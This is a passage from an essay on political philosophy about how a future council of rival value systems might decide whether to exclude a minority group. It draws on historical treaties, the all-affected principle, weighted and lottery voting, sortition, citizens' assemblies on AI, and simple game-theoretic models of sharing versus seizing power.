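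The line gave Portugal a claim to Brazil. The two crowns largely kept to the treaty and formally abandoned it only in 1750. This modestly supports Forethought's hope that rivals can keep a bargain without a stronger power to enforce it, although neither crown was ever in a position to take everything.

The people who already lived on these lands took no part in the negotiations. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, the negotiators didn't consider local populations or their borders at all. Other European rulers were also left out. Francis I of France later asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him, and unlike the local populations, he had ships he could use to challenge the treaty.

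When Spain and Portugal negotiated the Treaty of Tordesillas, neither knew how much land lay on each side of the line, so each had a reason to be fair to the other. Their ignorance gave them no such reason to be fair to the people of Brazil, because both knew they were Catholic monarchies and would never be in the position of a Brazilian village, however the voyages turned out.

### Bargainers still know their values

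A and C would be in much the same position. They may not know which of them will win, but A knows that it values the freedom to leave, and C knows that it wants more minds. Suppose they have even chances and the same logarithmic utility as in Forethought's example, and consider promising to leave 100 units either to the loser or to B. This is how A would see the choice:

| Promise | A's utility if A wins | A's utility if C wins | A's expected utility |
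|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The winner leaves the loser 100 units | 3.996 | 2.004 | 3 |
| The winner leaves B 100 units | 3.996 | 0 | 1.998 |

Leaving 100 units to the loser protects A at little loss, because A might be the loser, but leaving them to B gives A no protection, because A can't turn out to be B. A would lose only 0.002 by doing so, and would probably agree if it cared about B even slightly. But the table includes only A's own resources. If A and C both dislike B, neither gains by protecting it, and each may welcome the other's help in excluding it.

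The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 was a bargain with this result. Neither Catholics nor Lutherans in the Holy Roman Empire had managed to defeat the other, and they agreed that each ruler could choose either faith for his own territory. Both sides rejected Calvinism, and the treaty gave it no protection. Calvinists gained legal recognition only in 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia ended thirty years of war.

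Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that their theory has "little relevance" for a society with sharp racial, religious or class divisions, if these make coalitions predictable and one coalition is clearly ahead when the constitution is written. They thought the problem would usually be manageable, because people move between groups and alliances shift. But B's members might not leave B, and if A and C both reject B's way of life, anyone can predict how A and C will vote.

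B would be much safer if it had some chance of winning. A could then offer B 100 units if A won, in return for 100 units from B if B won. On the same figures, the exchange would be worth making if B's chance were more than about 1 in 900. A large enough dislike could still outweigh the gain. Uncertainty about power therefore gives some protection to weak groups that might become strong, but none to a group that everyone knows will stay weak. Hobbes's argument from equality had the same problem.

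### Could people be uncertain about their own future values?

Mason's argument about descendants would help B more if it were about beliefs instead of wealth. A's delegates might think that some of their great-grandchildren will want to live in a closed religious community, or that A might come to believe that B was right about children. Protecting B would then also protect A's own future members, so the delegates would have a selfish reason to support it.

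Forethought briefly considers this kind of uncertainty. Each power might be unsure how its values will develop, especially if its leaders take advice from AI systems they don't fully understand or trust. Forethought treats this as a reason to make agreements that last for a limited time, and compares them to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959. That treaty provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories didn't know how much the continent's resources would be worth to them. A review would help B only if B still had members and somewhere to live by then.

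Forethought also describes bets on moral discoveries. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is true, in which case each unit of resources could do 100 points of good instead of 1. She and Ben will each have 50 units either way. They agree that Ben will give Ava all his units if the theory is true, and she will give him 6 of hers if it is false. The good Ava expects to do rises from 545 points to about 1,040, and Ben's expected holding rises from 50 units to 50.4. They would need a judge they both trusted, perhaps an AI arbiter, to decide whether the theory was true.

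B could make a similar bet with A, getting fewer stars if a long inquiry condemned closed settlements and more if it vindicated them. But B would need a share of the stars before it could stake any. Ava and Ben also know in advance what they will want in either case, because they are uncertain about the moral facts, not about whether they will become different people.

A delegate who expects her group's values to change may still not want to protect the new ones. She has a reason to keep a place for B if she thinks her descendants might join it because they had learned something, but a reason to exclude B while she can if she thinks they would join only because B had misled them. The Catholics at Augsburg took the second view. They foresaw that some of the bishops who ruled territories might become Lutherans, so the settlement required any who did to give up their office and its lands.

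The delegates would also have to be unable to stop the change. If the claims in *AGI and Lock-in* are correct, a group with very advanced AI could preserve its present values for as long as it liked, and would then not have this kind of uncertainty. The uncertainty is therefore most likely to help B early on, before A and C can lock in their values.

The council could check whether its delegates had any such uncertainty. Before anyone proposed an exclusion, it could ask each delegate how likely her group was to hold very different values in two hundred years, and whether she would want those later members to get their way. Delegates who thought a change fairly likely and answered yes to the second question would have a reason to make every exclusion difficult. B would probably get little support from a delegate who was certain her group would never change, or who would regard any change as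 a betrayal.

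## Should those affected decide, or be disqualified?

If B had votes of its own, it would depend less on what A's delegates expect of their descendants. Nobody has more to lose from an exclusion than B's members, but two old rules conflict on whether they should therefore help decide it. The all-affected principle holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, while the maxim against judging one's own cause holds that they should stand aside.

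The Justinian Code contains both the rule that those affected should decide and the rule that they should be disqualified. In *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, Warren (2017) traces the first, the all-affected principle, back at least to the Code's line "what touches all must be approved by all". That line was a private-law rule about guardians who shared responsibility for a ward. Political theorists have made it a principle about who should vote only in recent decades.

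### What counts as being affected

The philosopher Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of Barsebäck, a nuclear plant that Sweden built just across the water from Copenhagen. Swedish voters controlled the choice of site through their parliament. The Danes had almost no say, although they would probably have suffered most from a serious accident. Most people would agree that something was wrong with this, but the principle that those affected should decide has several versions, which would include different people in the decision.

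| Version | Who gets a say | A vote on whether a star goes to B or C |
|---|---|---|
| Actual effects | People whose lives the result changes | Nobody can list the voters until the vote is over |
| Possible effects | People whom any possible decision might affect | Everyone votes |
| Stakes | People who would do better under one of the options than under another | B and C vote, but D doesn't if the result makes no difference to it |
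| Probable effects | People who may have a stake, with more say the likelier it is | D gets a small say if B might become a troublesome neighbour |
| Subjection | People whom the law binds or the authorities can coerce | B votes, because the council would turn back its ships |

Arrhenius doubts that the last version is narrower than the others, although it looks narrower. The Swedish law that requires seat belts in cars binds him even if he never gets into one. In the same sense, South African law binds people who have never been to South Africa, since the authorities could prosecute them if they went there and broke it.

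B has a strong claim to a say under every version, so the choice of version mainly determines who else gets a vote. A's claim is less secure. Arrhenius thinks that disgust at what other people read, or do in their bedrooms, should give nobody power over those people, however miserable it makes the person who feels it. So hating the thought of B's settlements doesn't by itself give A's members a vote. They can reply that they are speaking for the children there, but then they would be representing the children's stake rather than their own.

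### Who decides who is affected?

In 1983 the political theorist Frederick Whelan described what he called the boundary problem. Before the people affected by a decision can vote on it, someone has to decide who they are. If the people affected by that choice must also make it, someone first has to decide who belongs to that group, and so on forever. Whelan concluded that the all-affected principle is impossible to follow.

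Arrhenius answers that we can settle whom a decision affects by evidence and argument, without a vote. Similarly, utilitarians want to maximise well-being, but they don't define it by asking which definition would make people happiest. He defends the principle as an ideal for comparing voting systems, which leaves open how any particular system should work.

This removes the paradox, but the council would still need someone to weigh the evidence. C's delegates will argue that every digital mind counts, and A's will argue that the loss of a soul is not a real effect. Each group gains votes if its argument succeeds, so the maxim applies to choosing the voters as much as to reaching the verdict.

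Who is affected can also depend on which decision is made. Suppose one policy would give group X 10 units and take 10 from group Y, while another would give X 5 and leave Y as it is. The political philosopher David Miller pointed out that if "affected" means better or worse off than before, Y deserves a vote only if the first policy wins, which nobody knows in advance. Robert Goodin was willing to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, even if that meant the whole world. Arrhenius prefers to compare the options with each other. Y would be 10 units worse off under the first policy than under the second, so Y gets a vote whichever policy wins, while people who would do equally well under both don't.

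That works once somebody has chosen the options, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses them. If the council asks whether a star should go to B or C, B votes. But if it asks whether the star should go to C or stay empty, B loses its vote because it gets nothing either way. Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that we have to settle three things together: where and to whom decisions apply, who makes them, and which issues are on the agenda.

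Hultin Rosenberg's *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (2020) offers a version that is harder to manipulate. It includes everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. The council could foreseeably give B a star or refuse it one, so B would have a vote on every question. This seems the best version for the council, although it includes very many people.

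### Can the council follow both rules?

People affected by a decision can have a say in it without having a vote. Robert Nozick attacked the all-affected principle with the case of four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer matters a great deal to all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that the principle allows different kinds of influence. The woman has a veto, and the suitors may send flowers and poems, which she can ignore.

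Courts let defendants speak but keep them off the jury, much as the suitors are treated. If having a say means only being heard, the two rules don't conflict. B could accept this from a jury of strangers, but being heard by A and C would be worth much less to it.

Most democracies give people more than a hearing by separating lawmaking from judging. Landlords and tenants all vote for the legislators who write the rent laws, but no landlord judges a dispute with his own tenant. The council could let everyone, including B, vote on the conditions that any settlement must meet, and then ask people from D to judge whether B meets them. This would work well for questions of fact, such as whether B teaches its children that they can leave. It fails if the conditions decide the case. For example, if only B wanted a closed settlement, a general ban on closed settlements would decide the case against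 B before D judged anything.

Another possibility is to let interested parties vote as long as none can decide alone. Suppose groups A and C have 45 votes each, group B has 10, and a motion needs 51 to pass. Any two groups can outvote the third, so B has as much power as A under the voting rule. Arrhenius calls this potential influence and distinguishes it from probable influence, a voter's chance of being decisive in the situation at hand. If A and C are sure to vote together against B, then B's probable influence over its own case is zero.

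Voters with few votes may not even have potential influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, mention a voter with one vote who can never change the result because she faces three others with two votes each.

Raising the threshold to 91 votes would protect B, because A and C together have only 90. But B would then have a veto in its own case, and so would any group of the same size that wanted to create minds in order to torture them. No threshold can protect B without also protecting that group, because it applies regardless of what a group wants to do.

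### Votes in proportion to the stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give people power "proportional to individual stakes". A stake is the difference the options make to a person's interests, and strong feelings alone don't create one. They worry mainly about a majority with little at stake imposing a great loss on a minority.

They show that weighted votes can prevent this. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well person i's interests do under option x, and let f be a function that can give extra weight to gains for people who are badly off. When the choice is between x and y, each person's vote has the weight

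|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|.

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the votes on each side add up to what that side would gain. So x wins exactly when the sum of f(Iᵢ(x)) over everyone is greater than the sum of f(Iᵢ(y)). The rule also can't rank x above y, y above z and z above x, as simple majority voting sometimes does.

Suppose group A has 90 members and group B has ten, five of them children. If B is excluded, each member of A gains 1 unit and each member of B loses 12.

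| Voting rule | For exclusion | Against exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 90 | 10 |
| Weighted votes, with B's founders voting for the children | 90 × 1 = 90 | 10 × 12 = 120 |
| Weighted votes, with A voting for the children | 90 × 1 + 5 × 12 = 150 | 5 × 12 = 60 |

Weighting saves B in the second row, but it also reverses the maxim, because people get more votes the more they have to gain or lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let B keep its votes while it is on trial. They argue that even criminals keep their stake in political decisions, so depriving them of the vote is usually unjustified. That is a good reason to let B vote on the council's general rules, but a weaker reason to let it vote on whether it has broken them. Prisoners who can vote in elections, for example, still can't vote on their own appeals.

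The last row shows that the choice of trustee can matter more than the weights. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think parents are good judges of their children's short-term interests, but would let the whole electorate represent the children on the main political issues. In this example A makes up nine tenths of the electorate, so A would mostly decide how the children are represented. That serves the children well if A is right about them, but the council was supposed to find out whether A is right.

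Somebody also has to supply the figure of 12, and B has an incentive to say 20. Theorists don't even agree on how to turn stakes into votes. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, raise serious objections to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method and defend a rival criterion based on personal autonomy.

The proportional rule is still useful where some people have far more at stake than others. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that individuals and groups should control matters in which only they have a stake. On that basis, B's adults could have a veto over how they pray, eat and work. They would share the decision about a star with C, which also wants it. They would have no veto over whether a grown-up child may leave, because the child has more at stake than they do.

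### Most of those affected don't exist yet

The council's decision would matter most to people who are not yet alive, and it would help determine who they are. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, divides future people into three groups. Necessary people will exist whatever we decide. Actual people will exist because of what we decide. Merely possible people would have existed if we had decided differently.

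Tännsjö thinks that, more than a few generations ahead, major political decisions affect hardly anyone who would have existed whatever we decided. A new economic policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, so different children are born. Derek Parfit, whom he quotes, thought that after three centuries nobody in the community would have been born whichever policy was chosen. Someone who owes her existence to a policy can't say that it made her worse off. Tännsjö concludes that we do not affect distant future people at all, in the ordinary sense of the word. He considers this good news for the all-affected principle, which then doesn't require us to give them a vote.

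The conclusion is a problem for A, which claimed to speak for the children of B's future settlements. If the council excludes B, those children will never be born, and if it admits B, they will exist only because of that decision. Either way, the principle gives them no say. Tännsjö thinks we must still consider them, because he holds that an action can be wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular.

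The council could instead appoint representatives for everyone who might exist. Tännsjö imagines a choice between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. With one vote each, the eleven billion win. Weighting votes by how much each person has at stake reverses the result. If a very happy life is worth 90 units and a barely worthwhile one is worth 1, the happy people have 900 billion votes against 11 billion. But a trillion people with barely worthwhile lives would have a trillion votes and defeat the happy people. The representatives would in effect be applying total utilitarianism. Tännsjö accepts this result, but he expects most people to reject it.

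He recommends that voters on such decisions try to find the morally correct answer instead of defending their interests. Condorcet's jury theorem offers some hope that this would work. If each voter is independently 60% likely to be right, a majority vote among three people is right about 65% of the time, and among 101 people about 98%. But if each is only 40% likely to be right, the majority vote among 101 is right about 2% of the time. A bias that most voters share could easily push them below one half, and voters who learned about B from the same few sources are hardly independent. So if the vote is a search for the truth, having a stake is a reason to distrust a voter's judgment, as the maxim says, rather than a qualification.

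Nobody can ask the children of B's future settlements whether the settlements should exist. But a later decision on whether to unlock the doors would affect people already living there, who could vote on it. The all-affected principle therefore supports leaving that question open until they can vote. This rules out both a permanent exclusion and a permanent promise to B that its settlements may stay closed.

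### A place for every value system

Perhaps the council doesn't have to judge B. In his August 2025 forum post *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, Tyler John proposes aligning AGI to a process that responds to everything each person values and how strongly they value it. He calls this deep democracy and offers it as the next-best option for people who can't align AGI to their own values, or who think it would be wrong to try. It would prevent a dictator or a bare majority from deciding everything, hedge against one mistaken moral theory taking over, and give "what you specifically care about" some place in the future.

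This would greatly relieve B. Whether it would get its place depends on the mechanism. John mentions quadratic voting and bargaining theory as attempts at the ideal.

In quadratic voting, people receive a budget of credits, and casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits. Suppose everyone has 100. B's ten members spend everything on their own survival, which gives them ten votes each, or 100 in all. A's 90 members lose with 90 votes if they spend one credit each on excluding B, but win with 180 if they spend four each. The method takes account of how much people care, but a yes-or-no question can still end with B getting nothing.

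Bargaining can give each side a share instead. The mathematician John Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose B and C are dividing 100 stars and value each star equally.

| If they don't agree | B's share of the deal | C's share of the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets any stars | 50 | 50 |
| C takes 80 and the rest stay empty | 10 | 90 |
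| C takes all 100 | 0 | 100 |

B's place is secure only if C can't simply take what it wants. So the important choice is what happens if there is no deal, and somebody with a stake in the outcome will probably make that choice.

Giving every value system weight also can't mean satisfying all of them. A wants people to be free to leave any settlement, including B's, so B can have its closed settlements only if A doesn't get everything it wants.

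### Majority bans and threats

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) presents trade between value systems as more promising than everyone coming to agree. If most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a few want as much total well-being as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the few could have every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get almost everything it wanted. On some views, a tiny share of resources would be enough for a nearly ideal future.

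Majority rule can prevent such trades, because a majority may ban something that it values little but a minority values highly. B may need only one star, which C would hardly miss. If A and C vote to forbid closed settlements everywhere, B loses nearly everything it cares about and C gains very little. A gains more, since it objects to the settlements, but it might do better by trading. A could offer B ten more stars in exchange for letting adults leave, and both might prefer that to the present position.

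Such offers have a serious drawback, because once A pays people to open their doors, someone else has a reason to lock doors in order to be paid. Forethought gives a similar example in which Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whatever he does, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

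Carrying out even a few threats could ruin the future if bad things count for much more than good ones. Suppose people spend 98% of all resources on good things and 2% on carrying out threats, and each unit of harm cancels out 50 units of good. The total is 98 − 2 × 50 = −2, which is worse than an empty universe. Forethought adds that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. It is also unsure whether the parties could agree on a stable legal system that prevented threats. Forethought says it has not looked into the subject closely, and there is little public research because writing about threats might encourage them.

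This is probably the best argument against promising every value system a place no matter how its holders act. Someone who would use a share of the stars mainly to threaten others should not get one. But the argument is about conduct more than values. Alice doesn't hate animals, and she would leave them alone if Bob had nothing to give her. A council could forbid threats and take away the means of carrying them out without deciding which values deserve to survive.

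B would have a good defence against the charge. Its founders want closed settlements for religious reasons and would build them even if A offered nothing. A group that announced plans for closed settlements only after hearing of A's offer would look much more like Alice. The difference is what each group would have done if nobody could offer it anything, which outsiders may find hard to establish. A and C should not judge this, because a finding against B would give C its stars and A the ban it wanted.

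## Choosing the judges by lot

If A and C should not decide whether B is making threats, somebody else has to, and A and C will both want to choose that person. A lottery would prevent them from doing so. Sortition, the practice of choosing decision-makers by lot, is much older than elected parliaments, and the political theorist Peter Stone has explained what it can and can't do.

### What a lottery keeps out

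People appoint judges for good reasons, such as a candidate's patience or experience, and for bad ones, such as her promise to vote for C. A fair draw ignores both, which Stone calls the sanitizing effect. According to a review of his 2011 book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks a lottery is appropriate when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones.

On that test, it matters whether the council draws the verdict or only the judges by lot. Drawing the verdict would keep C's greed from affecting the result, but it would also exclude the evidence about children in B's settlements. Judges drawn by lot could still hear that evidence. In *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone relay the point that ignoring reasons when choosing officials can make the whole process more reasonable, since special interests have no part in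 the choice.

The lottery does not remove the reasons a judge already has to favour one side. Someone who has hated B since childhood will hate it just as much after being chosen. Random assignment did not stop the Israeli small claims judges from favouring their own ethnic group.

### Athens, Venice and American courts

The Athenians were worried about bribery. In the *Athenian Constitution*, Aristotle names Anytus, on trial for the loss of Pylos, as the first man to bribe an Athenian jury. He also describes how, by the fourth century BC, the city drew jurors by lot using a stone slab cut with rows of slots. Officials hung up tickets bearing the men's names, then drew black and white dice to decide which groups of five would serve. A second draw sent each juror to a particular court, and he carried a staff in that court's colour so that he couldn't slip into another. Officials even drew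 lots for the job of hanging up the tickets, in case a regular ticket-hanger learned to cheat.

A litigant therefore couldn't know which few hundred men to bribe until the trial was about to start. Choosing jurors at the last minute seems to have mattered as much as choosing them by lot. The Athenians moved decisions about public buildings from their Council to a jury because people thought the Council had shown favouritism. Council members were also chosen by lot, but they served for a year, which probably gave interested parties time to get to know them.

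Venice was more worried about powerful families. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, its ruling Great Council chose the head of state, the Doge, by alternating lots and votes. Thirty members were drawn by lot, and a second lot cut them to nine. The nine elected 40, who were cut by lot to 12. The 12 elected 25, who were cut by lot to nine. Those nine elected 45, who were cut by lot to 11. The 11 elected 41, who finally elected the Doge with at least 25 votes. In *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, Molinari (2020) thinks the process was meant to stop any family or clique from planting its own candidate and gaining permanent control.

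Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculated how a minority would do under these rules if 480 voters split into two factions. A minority of 138 (29%) would more likely than not reach a stage where neither side had enough votes and the two had to negotiate. So the system gave large minorities some bargaining power. But by the same method, a faction of 24 (5%) would reach that stage less than 1% of the time.

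Modern courts use lots to stop litigants from choosing their judge. Some American federal courts have divisions with a single judge, so a plaintiff who files there knows who will hear the case. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* says random assignment deters this "judge-shopping" and stops courts from matching cases to judges by the judges' supposed abilities. Mead's *Ending Judge-Shopping in Cases Challenging Federal Law* notes that every federal court already assigns cases randomly by default, with exceptions. In 2024 the Conference recommended drawing the judge from the whole district when a case could block a national policy. The ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reports that this recommendation is not binding, so a court can keep its old system.

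Random assignment would help B if the available judges differed. If every judge came from A or C, B would not get a better one by drawing again.

### What a group of 5% can expect

Suppose instead that the council draws a panel from the whole population, of which B makes up 5%. Each seat has a 95% chance of going to someone outside B, so the chance that a panel of n people includes no one from B is 0.95ⁿ.

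| Panel size | Average number from B | Chance of nobody from B | Chance of a majority from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.6 | 54% | About 1 in 2 million |
| 40 | 2 | 13% | Practically zero |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | Practically zero |

A panel of 100 will almost certainly include somebody who can explain B's way of life from experience. That is useful, but B can't expect to outvote the others, however large the panel is.

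The draw is fair in that everybody has the same chance of a seat, but B may still face 12 strangers who all dislike it. The philosopher John Broome made a similar point about two patients who need the same kidney. A lottery is the fair way to choose between them, but the loser gets nothing even though her need was just as great. Stone sees no moral advantage in giving the kidney to nobody, because he thinks wasting it would be unjust. His reviewer replies that the loser has still suffered unfair bad luck, because nobody could reasonably have expected her to stay out of the draw. B is in much the same position, because A and C would decide if it refused the draw.

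In ordinary courts this kind of luck partly evens out over many trials. In a hundred trials with juries of 12, about 46 juries would include somebody from B. An exclusion decision happens only once, so the luck has no chance to even out.

A larger panel also reflects the population's prejudices more accurately. If 60% of people would exclude B whatever the evidence, they would form a majority on a panel of 12 about 67% of the time, and on a panel of 100 about 97% of the time. So a larger panel is more likely to vote against B's members, even though it is more likely to include them. Delannoi and colleagues admit that sortition can do little if a majority has despicable preferences, though they doubt any other democratic method would do much better. A high threshold would help. If exclusion needed 75 votes out of 100, the prejudiced panelists would have enough votes on their own well under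 1% of the time.

### Drawing a single ballot

B would have a chance of winning under lottery voting, which theorists also call random dictatorship. Everyone writes down the outcome they want, and the outcome on one randomly drawn ballot wins. A group with 5% of the ballots has a 5% chance of winning.

Mowbray and Gollmann compared lottery voting with majority voting and the Venetian system. Under majority voting, a briber who controls about half the voters is certain to win. Under lottery voting, where one ballot decides, bribing 10% of the voters buys a 10% chance of winning, which might be worth the money for a prize as large as the long-term future. Lottery voting also gives factions little reason to compromise. If a winning candidate shared a fixed reward among his supporters, each of them would expect more in a small faction than in a large one. Under the Venetian rules, the best faction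 to belong to had about three quarters of the voters.

When lottery voting settles a decision made only once, a group with 5% of the voters has a 5% chance of getting everything and otherwise gets nothing. A cruel 1% would also have a 1% chance of getting everything, which is the danger that turned Yudkowsky against a lottery. Most people would reasonably refuse that gamble. Athens chose the president of its Council by lot, but the post was largely ceremonial and lasted a day.

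The gamble becomes easier to accept if the council divides the prize, for example by holding a separate draw for each of 100 stars. B would then get about five stars on average and have a 99.4% chance of getting at least one, which may be all it needs. But the cruel 1% would also have a 63% chance of getting at least one. The council would first need rules about what nobody may do on any star, and A would try to use those rules to forbid B's locked doors.

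### A citizens' assembly on AI

Most modern experiments with sortition are citizens' assemblies, in which a few dozen to a few hundred people hear evidence and make recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met in French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva.

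The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. In response, 734 people filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of them (about 2.5% of the 7,000) were willing to attend. The organisers then drew 40 members from the volunteers, adjusting each person's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

| | 734 respondents | 177 volunteers | 40 members |
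|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Placed themselves clearly on the right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The weighting reduced the shortage of right-wing members and turned the surplus of graduates into a shortage. It could correct only for things the organisers had asked about, and the 734 respondents may have differed from the people who didn't reply to the letter.

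The assembly produced 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI and labels for work made by humans. On average, its members came to see AI more favourably. EPFL published the results in February 2026 as a basis for further debate and reported no change in policy.

Assemblies can have more effect when a government asks for their advice. In 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended allowing abortion, and voters removed the constitutional ban the following year. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how 40 residents of Snohomish County, Washington, approved 35 recommendations on their county government's use of AI. Both outcomes could be reversed, and in each case voters or elected officials made the final decision.

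### Arguments for and against

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues that elections fail because voters know too little about their representatives' actions to hold them to account, while well-funded interests watch closely. Citizens chosen by lot don't have to pay for campaigns or worry about re-election. If the council chose delegates this way, C could not finance its favourite candidates, but it could still try to bribe the people selected.

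Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends ordinary citizens' competence. She argues that a large group of people who think differently can solve problems better than a small group of similar experts. In Landemore and Tang (2026), *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a global assembly independent of governments and AI companies. They think the companies and the two leading powers would be better off slowing down together, but each fears the others will race ahead. Outside evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its word, but a rival government would have no reason to trust evaluators the company had hired. Landemore and Tang want a witness all sides find credible. A and C might similarly accept a panel of strangers when neither would accept the other's nominee.

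One objection is that strangers know very little about closed settlements. They can learn from witnesses, as jurors do, and A's delegates aren't experts on B either. But whoever chooses the witnesses then has a lot of power. In the Swiss assembly, an EPFL professor gave the introductory lecture, and the members later proposed lasting funding for AI research, naming EPFL among the possible recipients. This doesn't show that anyone steered them, since they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and may have thought the research was worthwhile. Still, members can't easily notice what an organiser has left out. The council could reduce this problem by letting A, B and C each call the same number of witnesses.

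People running the draw can also interfere with it. *No Stratification Without Representation* (2019) cites a recruiter for the Irish assembly whom the organisers suspended for finding replacement members through personal contacts. The Athenians sensibly guarded against such interference by drawing their ticket-hangers by lot.

Low take-up is a more serious problem, because a small group that cares intensely can make up a large share of the volunteers. Suppose 2% of the population hate B so much that they would all agree to serve, while everyone else agrees at the Swiss rate of 2.5%. That 2% would then make up about 45% of the volunteers, and adjusting for age or education would not reveal it. Compulsory service, as for juries, would largely solve this. Paying people would help too, though some critics of Pericles complained that his pay for jurors had attracted the wrong sort of men.

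Supporters of sortition disagree about how much power to give such panels. In *What Sortition Can and Cannot Do*, Sutherland describes views ranging from an advisory role to everything an elected chamber does. He would limit the panels to judging proposals that others put forward. Delannoi and colleagues think randomly chosen citizens are most useful as guardians of the political process, for example by enforcing ethics rules on legislators. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests assemblies could set limits for officials before an emergency and review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

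These more modest jobs suit a randomly chosen council well. It could decide whether C's delegates had hidden a financial interest, or whether B had received a fair hearing, and could cancel the vote if B hadn't. Prejudice against B's way of life would probably affect those verdicts less than a verdict on whether B should survive. Wrongly ordering a new hearing would also matter less than wrongly excluding B forever.

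### Who makes the list?

Even an honest lottery can choose only from the people on its list, and someone has to decide who goes on it. Athens drew its jurors only from male citizens over thirty who owed the state no money. Venice restricted entry to its Great Council in 1297, and 70 of the 75 Doges elected under the 1268 rules came from families that already had a seat that year.

The council would have to decide whether digital minds belong on its list, which raises the same dispute as deciding who counts as affected. Including them also carries a practical danger, because C can add names faster than anyone else. If A and B have 1,000 people between them and C starts 9,000 new minds the week before the draw, C can expect 90 seats on a panel of 100.

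The council could close the list on a date before anyone had proposed an exclusion. That would prevent a last-minute flood of additions, but it wouldn't settle whether the minds C was already running should be on the list. The council couldn't settle that by lot either, because someone would first have to decide who could enter that draw.

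## Taking turns when the decision cannot be undone

Who may enter a draw matters so much because the losers get nothing. It would matter less if every group eventually held power. For example, A, B and C could take turns running the council for ten years each.

### Why people who take turns behave well

In *Politics*, Aristotle thought that citizens who regard one another as equals will naturally take turns holding office. Each looks after the others' interests while he governs, and later somebody else looks after his. Aristotle complained that men of his day wanted to be in office all the time because of the money in it. He also thought that people learn to rule by first being ruled. A delegate from A who had spent ten years under B's chairmanship would know more about B's way of life, even if she still disliked it.

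Aristotle was writing about citizens who were equal and alike, which A and B are not. But part of his argument depends only on self-interest. In Dixit, Grossman and Gul's *A Theory of Political Compromise*, two parties repeatedly divide a fixed prize, and whichever party is in power decides the division. They can still reach a tacit compromise, because the party in power may later lose it. Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, found that compromise is easier to sustain when the same group is less likely to stay in power. By that reasoning, ten-year turns would be safer for B than hundred-year ones.

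Vermeule's tennis players are in a similar position. They call their own lines, and they have little reason to be fair once the match is nearly over. Until then, their opposite biases may together produce calls close to those of an impartial referee. The arrangement is fragile even early on, because players who are trying to be fair still make mistakes in their own favour.

### When does sharing pay?

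A small model shows how much sharing depends on there being another round. In every period, A and C compete for a prize worth 1. They can share it equally, or one of them can seize all of it. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about the next period compared with this one, so it is higher when they are more patient.

If they share for ever, each gets

½ + ½δ + ½δ² + … = 1 ÷ [2(1 − δ)].

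Now suppose A seizes the whole prize once, and C makes sure that A gets nothing afterwards. A's total is 1. Sharing is at least as good for A if

1 ÷ [2(1 − δ)] ≥ 1, which means 1 − δ ≤ ½, or δ ≥ ½.

So A will share as long as the next period matters at least half as much to it as this one.

If A can seize everything for ever, it gets

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − δ).

Seizing is worth exactly twice as much as sharing, whatever δ is, so the gain from seizing grows with patience. When δ is 0.5, seizing is worth 2 and sharing is worth 1. When δ is 0.99, seizing is worth 100 and sharing is worth 50.

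Many seizures fall between these extremes. Suppose A keeps the whole prize until C reverses the seizure, after which A gets nothing. If C has a chance r of succeeding in each later period, seizing is worth 1 ÷ [1 − δ(1 − r)] to A, and sharing is worth at least as much only if δ ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + r).

| Chance of reversing the seizure in each later period | How patient A must be for sharing to pay |
|---|---|
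| 100% | δ of at least 0.50 |
| 50% | At least 0.67 |
| 10% | At least 0.91 |
| 1% | At least 0.99 |
| 0% | Sharing never pays |

Patience therefore protects turn-taking only if someone can reverse a seizure of control. This is a problem for the council because its most patient members may be those who care most about the long-term future, and they have the most to gain from settling it permanently.

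The model leaves out promises and conscience, and it assumes that a seizure always succeeds. If A's attempt succeeds with probability s and otherwise leaves A with nothing forever, A does better by sharing whenever s is below one half, no matter how patient A is. A and C might therefore leave each other alone if they were evenly matched and fighting was damaging, but B is weak and could not count on being left alone.

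### What people did when the winner kept everything

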